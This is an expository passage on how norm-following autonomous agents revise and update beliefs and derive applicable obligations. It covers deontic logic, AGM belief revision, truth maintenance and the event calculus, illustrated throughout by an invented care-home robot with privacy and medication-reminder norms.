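# How autonomous agents keep track of facts and decide which norms apply

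## What an agent must work out before it can follow a norm

An autonomous agent is a computer program or robot that senses its surroundings and chooses actions without a person approving each one. Many such agents have to follow norms, which are rules that oblige, forbid or permit something, usually under a stated condition. Much of the difficulty is in working out whether the condition is met. To follow the rule "do not discuss a patient's treatment in front of visitors", an agent must first work out who is in the room, whether that person counts as a visitor, and whether some other rule makes an exception for them.

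Logicians studied obligation before computer scientists did. In *Deontic Logic* (1951, reprinted 1957), the Finnish philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright outlined an elementary logic of obligation, a concept he said logicians had hardly treated. Ernst Mally had attempted one in 1926, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006), but the encyclopedia's supplement *von Wright's 1951 System and SDL* credits the 1951 paper with launching the field as an area of active research.

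Von Wright left only permission undefined and used it to define the other normative ideas. An act is forbidden if the agent may not do it, and obligatory if the agent may not leave it undone. Any obligation can therefore be restated as a prohibition, and vice versa. For example, an obligation to remind a patient is a prohibition on letting the time pass without a reminder.

### The processing loop

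An agent that follows norms must work out six things, and it must keep doing so for as long as it runs because the answers change.

1. **Observe.** The agent reads its sensors, its clock and any messages.
2. **Change the fact base.** The fact base is the set of statements about its environment that the agent currently accepts and reasons from. New observations may show that an old statement was wrong all along (correcting it is revision) or that the world has since changed (recording that is update).
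3. **Derive institutional facts.** Some facts hold only because a rule makes them hold. No camera can see that a woman is the nurse on duty; the agent gets there from her badge and the roster, by what researchers call a counts-as rule.
4. **Find the triggered norms**, meaning those whose conditions the fact base meets.
5. **Remove the defeated norms.** A defeated norm is a triggered norm that an exception or a stronger norm sets aside.
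6. **State what the remaining norms require.** These are the applicable norms, the ones that bind the agent now.

The agent then acts and starts again at step 1. Failing to comply with an applicable norm is a violation. If two or more norms are triggered and the agent cannot comply with all of them, there is a norm conflict.

Work on this loop often uses three terms from computer science. A knowledge base is a store of statements, often including general rules, that a program can query. An inference rule allows a program to add a new statement when it already has certain others. For example, the rule called modus ponens allows it to add "a reminder is due" when it has "the dose is due" and "if the dose is due, a reminder is due". A belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent is a program that keeps separate records of what it takes to be true, what it is meant to achieve, and which course of action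 it has currently settled on.

*BDI Agents* (Rao and Georgeff, 1995) describes the cycle that such an agent runs. The agent reads a queue of events, lists its options, picks some of them, adds these to its intentions, carries out an action, collects new events, and drops any goal that it has reached or can no longer reach. Its beliefs are the fact base. The cycle has no separate step for norms, so a norm-following agent has to add roughly steps 3 to 6 above.

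Their practical version also runs faster because it keeps beliefs simple. It stores plain statements about the current state of the world, with no "or" or "if". An agent built this way cannot record that the second person in a room is either a visitor or a nurse. It has to record one or neither, and that choice can determine whether a privacy rule applies.

### The care robot and its four norms

Consider an invented robot in a care home. It keeps the medication schedule, talks with residents in their rooms, and has four norms.

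| Norm | Type | Condition | Content | Deadline |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| N1 | prohibition | anyone besides the resident is present | discussing the resident's medication | none; it binds while the condition holds |
| N2 | obligation | a dose is due | reminding the resident | 15 minutes after the dose falls due |
| N3 | permission, as an exception to N1 | the other person is the nurse on duty | discussing the medication in front of that nurse | none |
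| N4 | obligation | a disclosure has reached a person not entitled to hear it | reporting the disclosure | none stated |

A norm's addressee is the agent it binds, which is the robot in all four norms. The robot gives its reminders aloud, so a reminder counts as discussing medication. N3 covers only the nurse, so if a nurse and a visitor are both in the room, N1 still binds the robot because of the visitor.

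The columns follow a long tradition of dividing norms into parts. In *The Analysis of Norms*, a chapter published by the Gifford Archives, von Wright listed six: the character (ought, may or must not), the content, the condition of application, the authority who issues the norm, its subject, and the occasion for which it holds. Software researchers keep most of these and add parts for time and enforcement. *Towards an Adaptive and Normative Multi-Agent System Metamodel and Language* (2021) lists an addressee, a condition that activates the norm, a condition that ends it, punishments and the norm's type. *Reasoning about Norms Revision* (2018) describes conditional norms with deadlines and sanctions as the common format, and as a reasonable compromise between what designers can express and how easily a program can reason about it.

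N2 is a template, and each dose that falls due creates a separate obligation with its own deadline. *A Framework for Automatic Monitoring of Norms that regulate Time Constrained Actions* (2021) gives the example of a driver who enters a restricted traffic area and then has 24 hours to pay 6 euros. Nobody can compute that deadline until the driver enters. The framework keeps two knowledge bases. One records the state of the world, and the other records the obligations that events have created and whether the agent has met them.

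An agent also needs to know what counts as meeting a deadline. *Practical Reasoning with Norms for Autonomous Software Agents (Full Edition)* (2017) allows an obligation to mean either that the agent must start the action before the deadline or that it must start and finish it by then. A reminder that begins ten seconds before the limit and ends ten seconds after it complies with N2 on the first reading but violates it on the second. N4 as written has no deadline, so a missing report never becomes a violation, and a real care home would have to add a deadline.

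Permission is the least settled of the three types. Von Wright distinguished two senses of it in the Gifford Archives chapter. An act is weakly permitted if no norm forbids it, and strongly permitted if the authority has also considered the act and decided to allow it. N3 is a strong permission. Reading the newspaper to a resident is only weakly permitted, since N1 to N4 do not address it.

Designers must therefore decide what an agent should do when its norms don't cover a case. *Practical Reasoning with Norms for Autonomous Software Agents* assumes a permissive society, where an act is permitted unless a norm forbids it. *Reasoning and Planning with Dynamically Changing Norms* (2026) uses the opposite default in its proofs, prohibitive closure, where an act is forbidden unless a norm allows it. Von Wright had already noticed a problem with prohibitive closure. If no norm mentions reading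 the newspaper, and everything without permission is forbidden, then both reading it and not reading it are forbidden, and an agent can't avoid both. The default works only in a weaker form, for example one that covers acts but not omissions.

The robot is invented, but research on care describes similar problems. *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings?* (2025) found that people with a stake in elder care ranked privacy above personalised conversation, because they feared data breaches and did not trust the robot's abilities. In *Considerations for End-User Development in the Caregiving Domain* (2024), a robot has to tell an anxious resident that her shower is late because of an emergency. When she asks who had the accident, the robot must not tell her, even though it may well have that information.

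N2 also has a counterpart in the simulated robot of *Virtue Ethics For Ethically Tunable Robotic Assistants* (2024). A resident snoozes a medication reminder once, then acknowledges it, but the robot detects that the medicine has not been taken. N2 requires a reminder, which the robot has already given, so it doesn't settle whether the robot should remind the resident again or report the incident to a care worker at once.

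### One pass through the loop

At 08:00 a dose falls due for Anna, a resident. Carla, a nurse, is in the room with her.

The robot's camera picks up two people, its reader picks up Carla's badge, and its clock shows 08:00 (step 1). The robot drops the earlier statement that Anna is alone and adds that Carla is present and that Anna's dose is due (step 2). The roster lists Carla for the morning shift, so the robot derives that she is the nurse on duty (step 3). These facts trigger three norms: N1, because someone besides Anna is present; N2, because Anna's dose is due; and N3, because the other person is the nurse on duty (step 4). N3 defeats N1 (step 5). The robot therefore has an obligation to remind Anna by 08:15 and permission to do it in front of Carla (step 6).

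The robot speaks at 08:02, and on its next pass it records that it has complied with N2 for this dose. N4 is not triggered, because Carla was entitled to hear what the robot said.

A visitor could open the door in the middle of the sentence. Rao and Georgeff treat this as a general dilemma for agents in a changing world. Reconsidering every choice at every step may take too much time, but carrying a choice through regardless may mean acting on facts that are no longer true. They propose that an agent commit to a course of action and reconsider it only when something potentially significant changes. For a robot bound by N1, a person entering the room must count as such a change.

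### Three ways to go wrong

**A wrong fact.** It is 08:00 again and Carla is elsewhere. Ben, a visitor, is sitting behind a curtain where the camera cannot see him. The fact base lists Anna as alone, so N1 is not triggered, and the robot reminds Anna aloud while Ben listens. Steps 3 to 6 all ran correctly. Rao and Georgeff chose "beliefs" over "knowledge" because beliefs give only the likely state of the environment, and assumptions about sensor accuracy sometimes fail in practice.

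Whether a norm is triggered or applicable thus always depends on whose fact base is used. According to the robot's fact base at 08:02, it has violated nothing, but a carer who can see Ben would record a breach of N1. Once the robot finds Ben behind the curtain, it has to correct its record of who was there, and the corrected record triggers N4. The opposite mistake also does harm. If the robot mistakes a coat on a chair for a person, it stays silent and Anna gets no reminder.

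The robot can miss an exception even when it observes everything correctly. Suppose Carla swapped shifts last night and nobody changed the roster. She is in the room and asks whether Anna has had her morning tablets. The robot recognises Carla and her badge, but it fails at step 3 because it cannot derive that she is the nurse on duty. N3 is not triggered and N1 still applies, so the robot refuses to answer Carla, even though she needs to know more than anyone else in the building.

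An exception can also be lost because of the order in which people state the norms. In the system described in *Reasoning and Planning with Dynamically Changing Norms*, a later permission that falls wholly within an earlier prohibition creates an exception to it, but a later prohibition that covers the whole of an earlier permission defeats it completely. If a manager entered the prohibition N1 and then the permission N3, the robot would talk to nurses, but if the manager entered them in the reverse order, it would not.

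N1 and N2 conflict when Anna's dose is due, Ben is in plain view, and the robot has correctly identified him as a visitor. N1 forbids the reminder, N2 requires it, and no exception covers Ben.

At 08:00 the two norms do not yet strictly conflict, because N2 allows 15 minutes. The robot can comply with both if Ben goes for coffee or steps outside when asked. If he is still there at 08:14, no action satisfies both. The robot then needs something beyond N1 to N4, such as a priority between the two norms. Better sensors or a more careful reading of N1 to N4 would not help, because nothing in them ranks one above the other.

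A robot can reveal private information even by declining to discuss it. *ICRA Roboethics Challenge 2023* (2023), which concerns service robots in an elderly care home, points out that a robot's duty to explain why it refuses an order may clash with another resident's privacy. For example, if the robot tells Ben, "I cannot discuss Anna's medication while you are here," he learns that Anna has medication to discuss.

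Von Wright's 1951 system rules out this third case. He thought ordinary language settled the matter, since we would refuse to call the same act both obligatory and forbidden. He also made it a law of his logic that nobody can be obliged to choose between forbidden alternatives, and he noted that Aquinas had allowed such a predicament only for someone whose own earlier wrongdoing had led to it. The robot, however, has done nothing wrong when Ben sits down. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists the principle that obligations never conflict among the contestable parts of standard deontic logic, and the principle seems a poor fit for an agent whose norms come from several authors. A privacy officer may have written N1 and a pharmacist N2, neither with Ben's case in mind.

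### Exceptions are not violations

On Monday morning the robot mentions Anna's tablets in front of Carla, the nurse on duty. On Tuesday morning it mentions them in front of Ben, when no dose is due and it has no other reason to speak. Videos of the two scenes would look much the same, because both would show a robot discussing medication while a second person listens.

On Monday N3 defeated N1, so N1 did not bind the robot and the robot owes nobody anything. On Tuesday N1 did bind the robot, and the robot broke it. The breach does not end N1, but it creates a new duty to report under N4. An obligation that arises when an agent violates another obligation is called a contrary-to-duty obligation, and N4 usually works as one.

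A designer who fails to distinguish the two will get one of the mornings wrong. If the program treats talking to Carla as an excusable breach of N1, it may file a report every time a nurse does her rounds. If it treats talking to Ben as another exception, it will never report anything. An agent can't learn the difference by watching what others do because, as von Wright observed, the fact that an act was performed doesn't tell us whether it was obligatory, permitted or forbidden.

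But N4 can apply without a violation. Suppose the care home decides that reminders outrank privacy. At 08:14, with Ben still in his chair, N2 now defeats N1, and the robot speaks without violating either norm. The robot must still make a report, because N4's condition requires only that Ben heard about Anna's medication and was not entitled to.

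## Keeping the facts current: revision and update, from 1979

When the robot finds Ben behind the curtain, it has to delete the statement "Anna is alone" and any conclusions it drew from it, such as that it can speak freely. But it should keep everything that had nothing to do with Ben, such as the time of Anna's next dose. Most of step 2 of the loop consists of working out which statements to delete.

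### Beliefs that keep a record of their reasons

Jon Doyle described a module he called a truth maintenance system in his 1978 master's thesis at MIT, and he published the design in a journal in 1979. As McAllester explains in *Truth Maintenance* (1990), the module maintained beliefs for a separate problem-solving program. The problem solver drew conclusions and passed its reason for each one to the truth maintenance system, which stored the reasons.

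In Doyle's system, a statement is *in* if it currently has a valid reason and *out* if it doesn't. A statement that is out isn't necessarily false. Each reason, which Doyle called a justification, has an in-list and an out-list of statements. It is valid when everything on the in-list is in and everything on the out-list is out.

Suppose the robot's justification for "Anna is alone" has "the camera shows one person" on its in-list and "part of the room is hidden" on its out-list. The robot then believes Anna is alone as long as the camera shows one person and the robot has no reason to think part of the room is hidden. From "Anna is alone" it derives "a spoken reminder is private".

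Then the robot detects the drawn curtain, and "part of the room is hidden" comes in. "Anna is alone" loses its justification and goes out, and so does "a spoken reminder is private", which depended on it. The dose time has other justifications, so it stays in. The robot still has no information about Ben, but it no longer assumes that he isn't there.

The system keeps the old justification, so if a carer draws back the curtain and the chair is empty, "part of the room is hidden" goes out and both conclusions come back in without new reasoning. If the robot had a second justification for "Anna is alone", such as a message from a carer who had just looked behind the curtain, the statement would have stayed in throughout.

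Doyle required the support for each belief to be well-founded, which means that the chain of reasons behind a belief never leads back to the belief itself. Otherwise, the robot could believe that Anna was alone because there was no visitor, and that there was no visitor because Anna was alone, and keep both beliefs after the camera evidence was gone.

The system also handles contradictions. Suppose the robot hasn't noticed the curtain, and its microphone picks up a man's voice. "Anna is alone" and "somebody else is in the room" are then both in. The system traces the two statements back to their underlying assumptions, which are beliefs that depend on something being out. It picks one of these assumptions and creates a reason for a statement on its out-list. Here it would bring in "part of the room is hidden", which removes the contradiction. If several assumptions are involved, the program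 has to choose which one to reject, and the justifications don't determine that choice.

### From repealing laws to changing beliefs

Legislators have the same problem. They may want to remove a rule that isn't written in the code but follows from several articles together. Say a care home's rulebook contains "nurses on duty may read medication charts" and "agency nurses count as nurses on duty during their shifts". It follows that agency nurses may read medication charts during their shifts. A manager who wants to end this permission could strike out either rule, and her aim alone doesn't determine which.

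Carlos Alchourrón, an Argentine philosopher of law, and David Makinson, a logician, studied such repeals mathematically. In *Hierarchies of Regulations and their Logic* (1981), they put a partial ordering on the regulations in a code, a ranking that may leave some pairs unranked. They used it to rank the remainders, the different sets of regulations that a repeal could leave standing, so that an otherwise indefinite repeal has a single result. They used the same kind of ordering to resolve contradictions in a code.

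The mathematics works just as well if the sentences are beliefs. Peter Gärdenfors, a Swedish philosopher, had come to belief change through his work on conditional ("if") sentences. In 1985, Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson published a joint paper. *On the logic of theory change* studies how to remove a proposition from a theory and how to revise a theory to include a new one. Researchers call the result AGM, after the authors' initials. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006), AGM and the work that grew out of it still form the core of the field.

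AGM represents an agent's beliefs as a belief set, a set of sentences that contains all its own logical consequences. If a robot believes "Anna is in bed", its belief set also contains "Anna is in bed or it is snowing in Lima" and infinitely many other useless sentences. No real agent works out all of these. The philosopher Isaac Levi defended the idealisation by interpreting a belief set as what the agent is committed to believing, whether or not it has worked it all out.

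AGM has three operations. In the table, K is the belief set and p is a sentence.

| Operation | What it does | When the robot needs it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Expansion, K + p | adds p and whatever now follows; removes nothing | it learns that Anna is awake, having had no view on the matter |
| Contraction, K ÷ p | removes p and enough else that p no longer follows; adds nothing | it learns that the camera was off, so it gives up "Anna is alone" without concluding that she has company |
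| Revision, K \* p | adds p and removes whatever would make the result inconsistent | it sees Ben, so it must accept "Anna is not alone" |

AGM doesn't prescribe a procedure for these. It lists conditions, called postulates, that any rational procedure should meet. According to the six basic postulates for revision:

- the result contains everything that follows from it;
- it contains the new sentence (this postulate is called Success);
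- it contains nothing that expansion wouldn't have given;
- if the new sentence doesn't contradict the old beliefs, revision is the same as expansion;
- the result is consistent, unless the new sentence contradicts itself;
- logically equivalent sentences have the same effect, so wording makes no difference.

Most of the basic postulates for contraction parallel these. The belief set stays logically closed, p is removed unless it is a logical truth, no new beliefs appear, nothing changes if p wasn't in the set, and the wording of p makes no difference. The exception is Recovery, which requires that an agent that removes p and then adds it back regain all its old beliefs. This is meant to keep the agent from giving up more beliefs than it has to.

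A formula called the Levi identity connects the operations:

K \* p = (K ÷ ¬p) + p

Revising by p means first removing "not p" and then adding p. Adding p is trivial, so the only hard step is the removal, which is called contraction.

Success is the most controversial of the revision postulates. It requires the robot to believe every report it gets, so one camera frame in which a coat looks like a person would make it give up "Anna is alone". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that an agent may reasonably find some statements too implausible to accept, and researchers have since built models that let it reject them. Success causes less trouble in law, where AGM began. Tamargo, Martinez and colleagues point out in *Time, Defeasible Logic and Belief Revision* (2021) that whoever enacts a norm wants it to end up in the legal code, although they doubt that AGM suits changes to norms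 in other respects.

### Contraction on a fact base of three sentences

Suppose the robot's fact base at 08:00 contains these sentences, each with a short name:

- *Empty room*: nobody was with Anna at 07:30.
- *No arrivals*: nobody has entered since 07:30.
- *Rule*: if nobody was with Anna at 07:30 and nobody has entered since, Anna is alone.

Together they imply that Anna is alone, but no two of them do. The robot then hears a cough from behind the curtain and has to contract by "Anna is alone".

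In AGM, a remainder is a subset that doesn't imply the unwanted sentence but would if any omitted sentence were put back. There are three remainders here, and each leaves out one sentence. A selection function picks the best remainders, and the robot keeps only the sentences that all the selected remainders share. This is called partial meet contraction and is written K ÷ p = ⋂γ(K⊥p), where K⊥p is the set of remainders and γ is the selection function.

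| Selected remainders | What the robot keeps |
| --- | --- |
| only the one without *Empty room* | *No arrivals* and *Rule* |
| the one without *Empty room* and the one without *No arrivals* | *Rule* |
| all three | nothing |

A robot with an excellent door sensor should select only the remainder without *Empty room*. It then adds "Anna is not alone", as the Levi identity prescribes, and can deduce that somebody was already with her at 07:30. If the robot discussed her tablets at 07:45, it may now have to report a disclosure under N4.

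A robot that trusts both of its observations equally should give up both and keep only *Rule*. *Rule* is close to true by definition, so the robot has no good reason to select the remainder that lacks it.

Maxichoice contraction always selects a single remainder, and full meet contraction selects all of them. Both give poor results on belief sets. If the robot revises by full meet and the new sentence contradicts its old beliefs, it keeps only the new sentence and its consequences. With maxichoice, the same kind of revision leaves it with an opinion on every question its language can express, including those on which it has no evidence. Partial meet contraction also allows selections in between. Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson proved that an operation on a belief set satisfies all six of their basic contraction postulates if and only if it is a partial meet contraction.

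The three-sentence fact base isn't a belief set, because it doesn't contain everything that follows from it. This matters when the robot changes its mind again. Suppose the robot kept only *Rule*, then learns that the cough came from the television. It again accepts that Anna is alone, but *Empty room* and *No arrivals* don't come back.

In a belief set, the beliefs given up would come back. A belief set that contains "nobody has entered" also contains "if Anna is alone, nobody has entered". That conditional does not help prove that Anna is alone, so every remainder keeps it. When "Anna is alone" returns, the conditional restores "nobody has entered".

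Recovery is welcome here, but it can also bring back beliefs that no longer have any support. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who reads in a book that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter. He finds out that the book is a novel and stops believing that she had any children. When a reliable source then tells him that she did have a child, Recovery makes him believe again that she had both a son and a daughter.

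The robot could make the same mistake with worse results. It believes, from an old badge reading, that Carla is in the room. When it learns that the reading is worthless, it gives up the belief that anybody is with Anna. Then it hears a cough and accepts that somebody is with her. Recovery restores the belief that Carla is in the room. Carla is the nurse on duty, so this belief triggers N3, and the robot discusses Anna's tablets even though the person who coughed may not be Carla.

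AGM keeps no record of the reasons for a belief. If the robot gives up the belief that the reader picked up Carla's badge, the postulates allow it to go on believing that Carla is in the room, because her presence doesn't imply that the reader picked up her badge. In Doyle's system, the belief that Carla is in the room would be dropped along with the badge reading and would need a new reason to be restored. AGM's behavior seems to me the wrong default for an agent whose exceptions depend on who is in the room.

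### Ranking beliefs, and changing one's mind twice

A selection function needs some basis for its choices. Gärdenfors and Makinson proposed ranking beliefs by entrenchment, which is roughly how useful a belief is and so how reluctant the agent should be to give it up. To revise by p, the agent keeps only the beliefs more entrenched than "not p", adds p, and then adds everything that follows from these together.

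In *Belief Revision I*, Huber (2013) gives the example of Sophia, who expects rain on Tuesday and sunshine on Wednesday, and who also thinks that weather forecasts are never wrong. Her belief about Wednesday is her least entrenched, and her belief about forecasts is her most entrenched. On Monday she learns that the forecast predicts rain on both days. She can't keep believing both that Wednesday will be sunny and that forecasts are never wrong, so she gives up the less entrenched belief, that Wednesday will be sunny.

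On Tuesday it is sunny after all. Sophia must give up either her belief that forecasts are reliable or her belief that the forecast predicted rain, since she may have misheard it. AGM doesn't determine which, because her ranking applied to her old beliefs, and Monday's revision produced a new belief set without a new ranking.

A robot that repeats the loop all day will be in Sophia's position almost at once. In 1997, Adnan Darwiche and Judea Pearl proposed that an agent revise its ranking along with its beliefs. Their version ranks possible worlds (complete descriptions of how things might be) by plausibility. When the agent learns p, the worlds where p is true keep their order among themselves, and so do the worlds where p is false. If a world where p is true was more plausible than one where p is false, it must stay more plausible.

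Several methods satisfy these conditions but give different results, so a designer still has to choose one. Huber also describes methods in which new information comes with a strength. On Tuesday, Sophia would learn both that it is sunny and that she trusts her eyes at least as much as the forecast. A robot could similarly tag each observation with how much to trust the sensor, and replacing those tags with probabilities would be a small change.

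### Discovery or change

AGM assumes that the room stays the same while the robot learns about it. In 1991 the database researchers Hirofumi Katsuno and Alberto Mendelzon argued that an agent needs a different operation, called update, when the room has changed.

Suppose the robot knows that exactly one person is in the room, and that it is either Anna or Ben. It then accepts the sentence "Anna is in the room". There are four possible worlds:

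| Possible world | Before | After revision (a discovery) | After update (a change) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anna in, Ben out | possible | possible | possible |
| Anna out, Ben in | possible | ruled out | ruled out |
| both in | ruled out | ruled out | possible |
| both out | ruled out | ruled out | ruled out |

If the robot hears Anna's voice through the door, it learns that she is in the room. The head count is still correct, so the robot rules out the world in which Anna is out. In the remaining world Ben is absent, so N1 is not triggered and the robot can give the reminder.

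If Anna has just walked in, the head count describes the room as it was before. The robot therefore changes each world that was possible just enough to put Anna in the room. The world with only Anna stays the same, and the world with only Ben becomes one with both of them. Ben may still be there, so the robot can't tell whether N1 is triggered and should look before it speaks.

Update violates one of the AGM postulates by design. "Anna is in the room" doesn't contradict what the robot believed, so under AGM the robot would simply add the sentence to its beliefs and conclude that Ben is out. If it treated every observation as new information about an unchanged world, it would watch Anna walk in, conclude that Ben wasn't there, and discuss her tablets in front of him.

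Update still gives a weaker answer than the robot's observation supports. If the robot saw Anna walk in, she must have been outside a moment earlier, so the one person in the room was Ben. Unless he left as she arrived, he is certainly still there. Update doesn't reach this conclusion because its input is only the sentence "Anna is in the room", without the event that made it true. Its weaker answer is right for a message such as "I've made sure Anna is in her room", which leaves open whether she was there all along. To reach the stronger conclusion when Anna walks in, the robot has to record events.

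### Facts that persist until an event ends them

Recording events leads to the frame problem, which John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described in 1969. A logical description of an event covers what the event changes but not what stays the same. From "Ben enters the room", the robot can derive that Ben is in the room, but not that Anna is still in bed or that her dose is still due. The designer could add a sentence for each fact that an event leaves unchanged, but with 20 kinds of event and 50 kinds of fact, that could take up to 1,000 sentences.

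Robert Kowalski and Marek Sergot's event calculus (1986) replaces those sentences with one general rule. The designer lists which facts each kind of event starts (or "initiates") and which it ends (or "terminates"). In the simplified form that later writers use, the rule is:

> A fact holds at time t if an event before t initiated it and no event between then and t terminated it.

Suppose Ben enters at 07:50, which initiates "Ben is present". Carla opens a window at 07:55, which neither initiates nor terminates that fact. At 08:00 the robot finds no event that terminated it, so Ben is still present and N1 is triggered.

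At 08:05 the receptionist reports that Ben left by the garden door at 07:58. The robot adds this event with its time and deletes nothing. If it recomputes who was present at 08:00, it concludes that Ben had already left.

One record of events can therefore serve for both revision and update. An event with the current time records a change in the world, and an event with an earlier time corrects the history. Applying N4 requires that history, because whether the robot must report something it said at 08:00 depends on who was in the room then, even if the robot learns this only later.

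Tamargo and colleagues describe a rule logic with similar persistence. A rule's conclusion is either transient, holding for one instant, or persistent, holding until something terminates it. For the robot, a cough would be transient and a visitor's presence persistent. To show that a persistent conclusion holds at time t, the program must find a rule that establishes it at t or earlier. It must also use a stronger rule to defeat each rule that supports the opposite at any point from then until t. Tamargo and colleagues mainly have obligations in mind, which stay in force until the agent complies with them, violates them, or somebody ends them.

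Facts can also carry their own time intervals. *Temporalised Belief Revision in the Law*, by Tamargo, Martinez and colleagues, describes a related model in which revision can shorten a fact's interval, whereas AGM would drop the whole sentence. Suppose the fact base records that Anna was alone from 07:30 to 08:30, and the robot learns that Ben was with her from 08:00 to 08:10. The robot would still believe she was alone before and after his visit.

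That operator suits laws better than observations, because it always suspends the statement or rule that directly yields the contradicted conclusion and never the premises behind it. Applied to the three-sentence fact base, it would suspend *Rule*, which is correct, and keep both *Empty room* and *No arrivals*, although one of them must be false. A legislature that overrides an old regulation wants this result, since the facts of the case haven't changed, but a robot that has found a visitor behind a curtain needs to give up one of its factual beliefs.

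Persistence also depends on a complete record of events. If Ben leaves and no sensor detects it, the fact base still lists him as present, and Anna gets no spoken reminders until someone corrects it.

### What the fact base leaves out

The event calculus assumes that an event did not happen if it was not recorded. This is a case of the closed-world assumption, which Raymond Reiter described in 1978. Under this assumption, a plain fact is false if it doesn't follow from the fact base. Many rule languages apply the assumption through negation as failure, where "not p" succeeds whenever the program tries and fails to prove p.

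The assumption works well for a railway timetable. If the timetable lists no train at 10:15, there isn't one, because the railway lists all its trains. The assumption can fail with a camera, because someone may be hidden behind a curtain.

When a norm has an exception, the assumption makes the robot's behaviour depend on the norm's wording. For example, "speak unless somebody else is present" and "stay silent unless Anna is alone" produce the same behaviour if the robot knows exactly who is in the room. But if the fact base has nothing about who is in the room, the robot can't prove that somebody else is present, so it speaks under the first wording. It also can't prove that Anna is alone, so it stays silent under the second.

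N1's wording is risky because it binds the robot only if somebody besides Anna is present, and an unseen visitor doesn't trigger it. N3 is safer when a badge reading is missing, because the exception then doesn't apply and the robot stays silent. But an unseen visitor is still a problem, because N3 lets the robot speak only if the nurse is the only other person there. If Carla is in plain view and Ben is behind the curtain, the robot proves that the nurse is present, fails to prove that anyone else is, and speaks.

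The closed-world assumption also fails when the fact base contains an "or". If the robot knows that exactly one of Anna and Ben is in the room, it can prove neither that Anna is there nor that Ben is. The assumption then makes both statements false, which contradicts what the robot knows.

In 1991, Michael Gelfond and Vladimir Lifschitz proposed a rule language with two kinds of "not", one for statements that the program can't prove and one for statements that it can prove false. With these, a designer could forbid the robot to discuss medication unless it can prove that nobody else is there. The robot would then stay silent more often and miss more reminders under N2, so the designer has to decide whether that is worse than sometimes discussing medication in front of other people.

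Another remedy is to make the closed-world assumption only where the record is complete. The roster suits this better than the camera does, but it can also have gaps, such as Carla's unrecorded shift swap.

### What belief change costs

Partial meet contraction considers every remainder, and update considers every possible world. Thirty yes-or-no facts give 2³⁰ possible worlds, more than a billion. Remainders multiply in the same way. Suppose the robot has 20 separate reasons to believe that Anna is alone, each made of one fact and one rule. To give up that belief, it must drop either the fact or the rule from each reason, so there are 2²⁰ remainders, or 1,048,576.

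In 1992, Thomas Eiter and Georg Gottlob studied how far an algorithm could avoid this kind of search. They considered the leading methods of revising and updating a fact base in propositional logic, the logic of "and", "or", "not" and "if". For each method, they worked out how hard it is to decide whether a given sentence follows from the changed fact base.

For most of the methods, deciding whether a sentence follows from the revised or updated fact base is complete for a complexity class called Π₂ᵖ, so computer scientists believe it is harder than ordinary logical consequence. With a fixed fact base, a program has to search for a possible world that makes the fact base true and the sentence false. After a revision or update, the program also has to check that each such world is close enough to the old beliefs to count, and that check can require another search.

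These are worst-case results. Eiter and Gottlob found that several of the methods take only polynomial time if the new sentence is short and the fact base consists of Horn rules, which have any number of conditions joined by "and" and at most one conclusion.

Natasha Alechina, Mark Jago and Brian Logan used such restrictions in 2006 and returned to Doyle's idea of storing reasons. Their agent believes only plain statements and their negations, and it derives new ones with if-then rules. Each derived belief keeps a list of the beliefs that support it, or several lists if the agent derived it in several ways. The agent also keeps track of which belief in each list it would give up most readily. To contract by a belief, that is, to stop holding it, the agent gives up that member of each list, and if the member was itself derived, the agent contracts by it in the same way.

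With 20 separate reasons for "Anna is alone", the agent makes about 20 removals without examining the million remainders. The running time grows only in proportion to the size of the stored beliefs and reasons. Alechina, Jago and Logan proved that the method satisfies every basic AGM postulate for contraction except Recovery. Losing Recovery matters little, given the problem it caused in the Carla example.

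In the same year, with Rafael Bordini and Jomi Hübner, they showed how to add a polynomial-time version to Jason, an interpreter for the BDI programming language AgentSpeak. Until then, AgentSpeak programmers had largely had to keep an agent's beliefs consistent themselves.

The speed comes from a much weaker logic. The agent can't store "exactly one of Anna and Ben is in the room", because its logic has no "or". It detects a contradiction only when it holds both a statement and its negation, so it can believe both "Anna is alone" and "Ben is present" unless the programmer has written a rule that connects them.

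It also can't reason backwards through a rule. When it gives up *Empty room* and accepts that Anna is not alone, it doesn't conclude that somebody must have been with her at 07:30, so it never checks whether it owes a report under N4 for what it said at 07:45. A programmer can add the backward rule, but has to remember to do so for every rule a norm might depend on.

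## Deriving obligations from facts: exceptions and violations, from 1987

Once the fact base is current, the robot works out what its norms require (steps 4 to 6 of the loop). For N2 alone, one step of modus ponens is enough.

Exceptions and violations make it harder to derive obligations from facts. When a norm has an exception, one new fact can cancel an obligation that the robot had derived correctly. Ordinary logic doesn't allow this, because adding a premise never removes a conclusion. After a violation, the robot has to work out what to do in a situation that its norms prohibit. Logicians encountered the problem of violations before the problem of exceptions.

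### Chisholm's four sentences

In 1963 the American philosopher Roderick Chisholm published a puzzle about a man called Jones:

1. Jones ought to go and help his neighbours.
2. It ought to be that, if he goes, he tells them he is coming.
3. If he doesn't go, he ought not to tell them he is coming.
4. He doesn't go.

The four sentences seem consistent, and none seems to follow from the others. Sentence 3 is a contrary-to-duty obligation. The robot is in a similar position after it mentions Anna's tablets to Ben. It ought to disclose nothing. If it discloses nothing, it ought not to file a report, but if it discloses something, it ought to file one.

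Standard deontic logic, which grew out of von Wright's 1951 system, can't represent Jones's situation. In this logic, O p means "it ought to be that p" and is true if p is true in every ideal world, a world where everything is as it should be. If O p and O(p → q) both hold, so does O q. O p and O ¬p can't both hold, because p and "not p" would then both be true in every ideal world. As *Models of the Chisholm set* (2016) points out, that would leave no ideal worlds.

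With h for "Jones helps" and t for "Jones tells them", the four sentences become O h, O(h → t), ¬h → O ¬t, and ¬h. Two short inferences then lead to a contradiction:

- O h and O(h → t) give O t, so Jones ought to tell them.
- ¬h → O ¬t and ¬h give O ¬t, so Jones ought not to tell them.

Parent and van der Torre (2017), in *Detachment in Normative Systems*, distinguish two kinds of inference that derive a new obligation from a conditional one. Deontic detachment also requires an obligation to make the condition true, while factual detachment requires the condition to be true in fact. Each seems harmless on its own, and an agent that reasons from its fact base can hardly do without factual detachment.

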